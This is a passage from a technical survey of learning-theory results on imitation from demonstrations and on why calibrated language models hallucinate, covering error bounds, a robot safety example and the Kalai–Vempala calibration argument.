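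Weighted voting among N candidate rules, a method Kleinberg and colleagues later adapted to language generation, makes at most log₂ N errors, even though the learner never observes an error. A simple majority vote among the consistent rules can make a number of errors proportional to N. If the questions are instead drawn at random, the learner can reach an error rate of ε with a number of demonstrations proportional to (log N)/ε. If the demonstrator also makes errors, the number needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's accuracy can grow like (log N)/ε².

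This bound applies to the same two languages for which prompted generation allowed unlimited errors. In Joshi and colleagues' model, the demonstrator always answers the question that the learner has just answered. After the prompt b, the learner would see a correct string that begins with b, so it would make at most one error. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the example need not be related to the prompt. The first model is like a supervisor who shows an imitator what to do in each situation right after it has acted, while the second is like a library of demonstrations that may not include the situation.

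An error bound of log₂ N can still be large. Joshi and colleagues note that if each rule is a neural network with 32-bit parameters, log₂ N is at most 32 times the number of parameters. For a network with one million parameters, the bound is 32 million errors. Unsafe demonstrations raise the bound further. For language generation, Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound of 2(M + log₂ N) errors when M of the examples are false, which comes to 30 errors with 1,024 candidates and five false examples.

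Joshi and colleagues also distinguish answering correctly from copying the demonstrator. If every answer is correct, a learner needs no data to answer correctly, but with infinitely many questions it can never learn how often the demonstrator chooses each answer. This resembles the gap between validity and exact breadth, although the two results concern different models of learning.

A learner that may give k answers, and errs only when all of them are wrong, makes at most log N errors, with the logarithm taken to base k + 1. With 1,024 rules, allowing three answers per question instead of one lowers the bound from ten errors to five. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that a learner allowed at least two answers keeps the faster 1/ε rate even when the demonstrator is imperfect. Giving several answers helps when someone can check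 them and pick a good one, such as a program that passes its tests. It does not improve safety if the imitator takes all k actions, because one unsafe action is enough to cause harm.

### What demonstrations leave out

The logarithmic bound requires a finite list that contains the true rule. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, examine what happens without either assumption. For infinite lists, they define a measure based on a tree of the adversary's possible moves and prove that it equals the smallest error bound a deterministic learner can guarantee.

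Demonstrations may be of little use if the true rule is not on the learner's list. Pour and colleagues compare the learner's errors with those of the best rule on the list, counting a rule as wrong on a question whenever its set of correct answers differs from the true set. With one list of three rules, a learner makes at most one error if the true rule is on the list, but otherwise its excess errors over the best rule can grow in proportion to the number of questions. If the learner is also told whether each of its own answers was correct, the excess grows only roughly like the square root of that number, provided there are finitely many possible answers and the corresponding tree measure is finite. This is a good reason to give an imitator feedback on its own actions when its list is wrong.

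Feedback can be essential even when the list is right. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study situations drawn at random, each with at most ℓ correct answers. One of their examples has three possible answers, which can be read as a robot stopping, going left or going right at an obstacle.

Under every candidate rule except one, stopping is always safe and only one of the two directions is safe in each situation, with no pattern to which one. Under the remaining rule, both directions are always safe and stopping never is. If the robot could see all the safe actions in a single situation, it would know whether stopping is safe and could then repeat one safe action forever. But if the demonstrator never stops, the robot can't tell whether stopping is safe.

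Suppose the robot stops in a fraction q of new situations. If stopping is unsafe, its error rate is q. If stopping is safe and the safe direction is random, its error rate averages (1 − q)/2. The robot minimizes the larger of these two rates by stopping a third of the time, which makes both rates one third. If the robot were told once whether stopping is safe, the problem would disappear. Similarly, demonstrators who never refuse a request do not reveal whether refusing would have been safe.

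Hanneke and colleagues turn this into an exact condition when there are finitely many possible answers. A class of rules is learnable from demonstrations if and only if the class formed by intersecting up to ℓ + 1 of the rules is learnable when the learner sees all the correct answers to each training question. Intersections matter because the learner cannot use a demonstration to distinguish between rules that all accept it, so it needs an action they all accept. The closure plays the same role in language generation. In the robot's case, the ordinary rules and the exceptional one agree only on a direction that follows no pattern, so no learner can predict it.

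Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number needed for error rate ε can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, compared with about 1/ε if the learner sees every correct answer. With at most two correct answers (ℓ = 2) and a target error rate of 1%, that is about 100 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is consistent with the faster rate of Joshi and colleagues, which applies to finite lists and depends on their length.

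| Model | What the imitator sees | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted generation (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | Demonstrations that need not match the situation | Countable list, robust prompts | Errors end at an unknown step |
| Answering in sequence (Joshi and colleagues) | One correct answer after each of its own | N rules, one of them true | At most log₂ N errors |
| Answering in sequence (Pour and colleagues) | The same | Any list that contains the truth, finitely many answers | Exact bound from a tree measure, possibly infinite |
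| Random questions (Joshi and colleagues) | One correct answer per training question | N rules, one of them true | Error rate ε from about (log N)/ε demonstrations |
| Random questions (Hanneke and colleagues) | One correct answer per training question | At most ℓ correct answers, learnable intersections | Error rate ε, but may need about 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations |

### Calibration and trained language models

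The generation game involves no probabilities, but a language model assigns a probability to every text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that accurate probabilities can themselves lead to false statements. They consider facts that nobody can infer from one another, such as people's birthdays.

Suppose a fifth of the statements of such facts in the training data concern facts that appear there only once. By a standard statistical estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, about a fifth of new statements from the same source would then concern facts that the training data lack. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur. A calibrated model must therefore give a total probability of about a fifth to claims that do not appear in its training data. It cannot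 distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of this probability goes to false claims.

Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang extended the argument to other kinds of error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare generating text with classifying statements as valid or invalid. A model can serve as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. If no available classifier separates valid from invalid statements well, a calibrated model's error rate must be at least roughly twice the classifier's, apart from some correction terms. They also argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" reward models for guessing.

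This is compatible with the result that producing valid strings can be easier than judging them, because a learner in the generation game may avoid everything it is unsure about, while a calibrated model has to spread its probability over the whole range of its training text. Calibration therefore acts somewhat like a breadth requirement, though this comparison is an inference, and neither set of theorems implies the other.

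For the same reason, hallucinations or a loss of variety in a trained model can illustrate the generation theorems but cannot test them. A test would need a known list of candidates, a precise distinction between valid and invalid outputs, and an endless run. A model that still makes errors might not have reached its last one yet, and a model whose answers all sound alike might do so because of choices its developers made in training. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also don't present their algorithm as a description of how language models work. They accept that developers should use the statistical regularities of language, and argue only that generation does not fundamentally depend on them.
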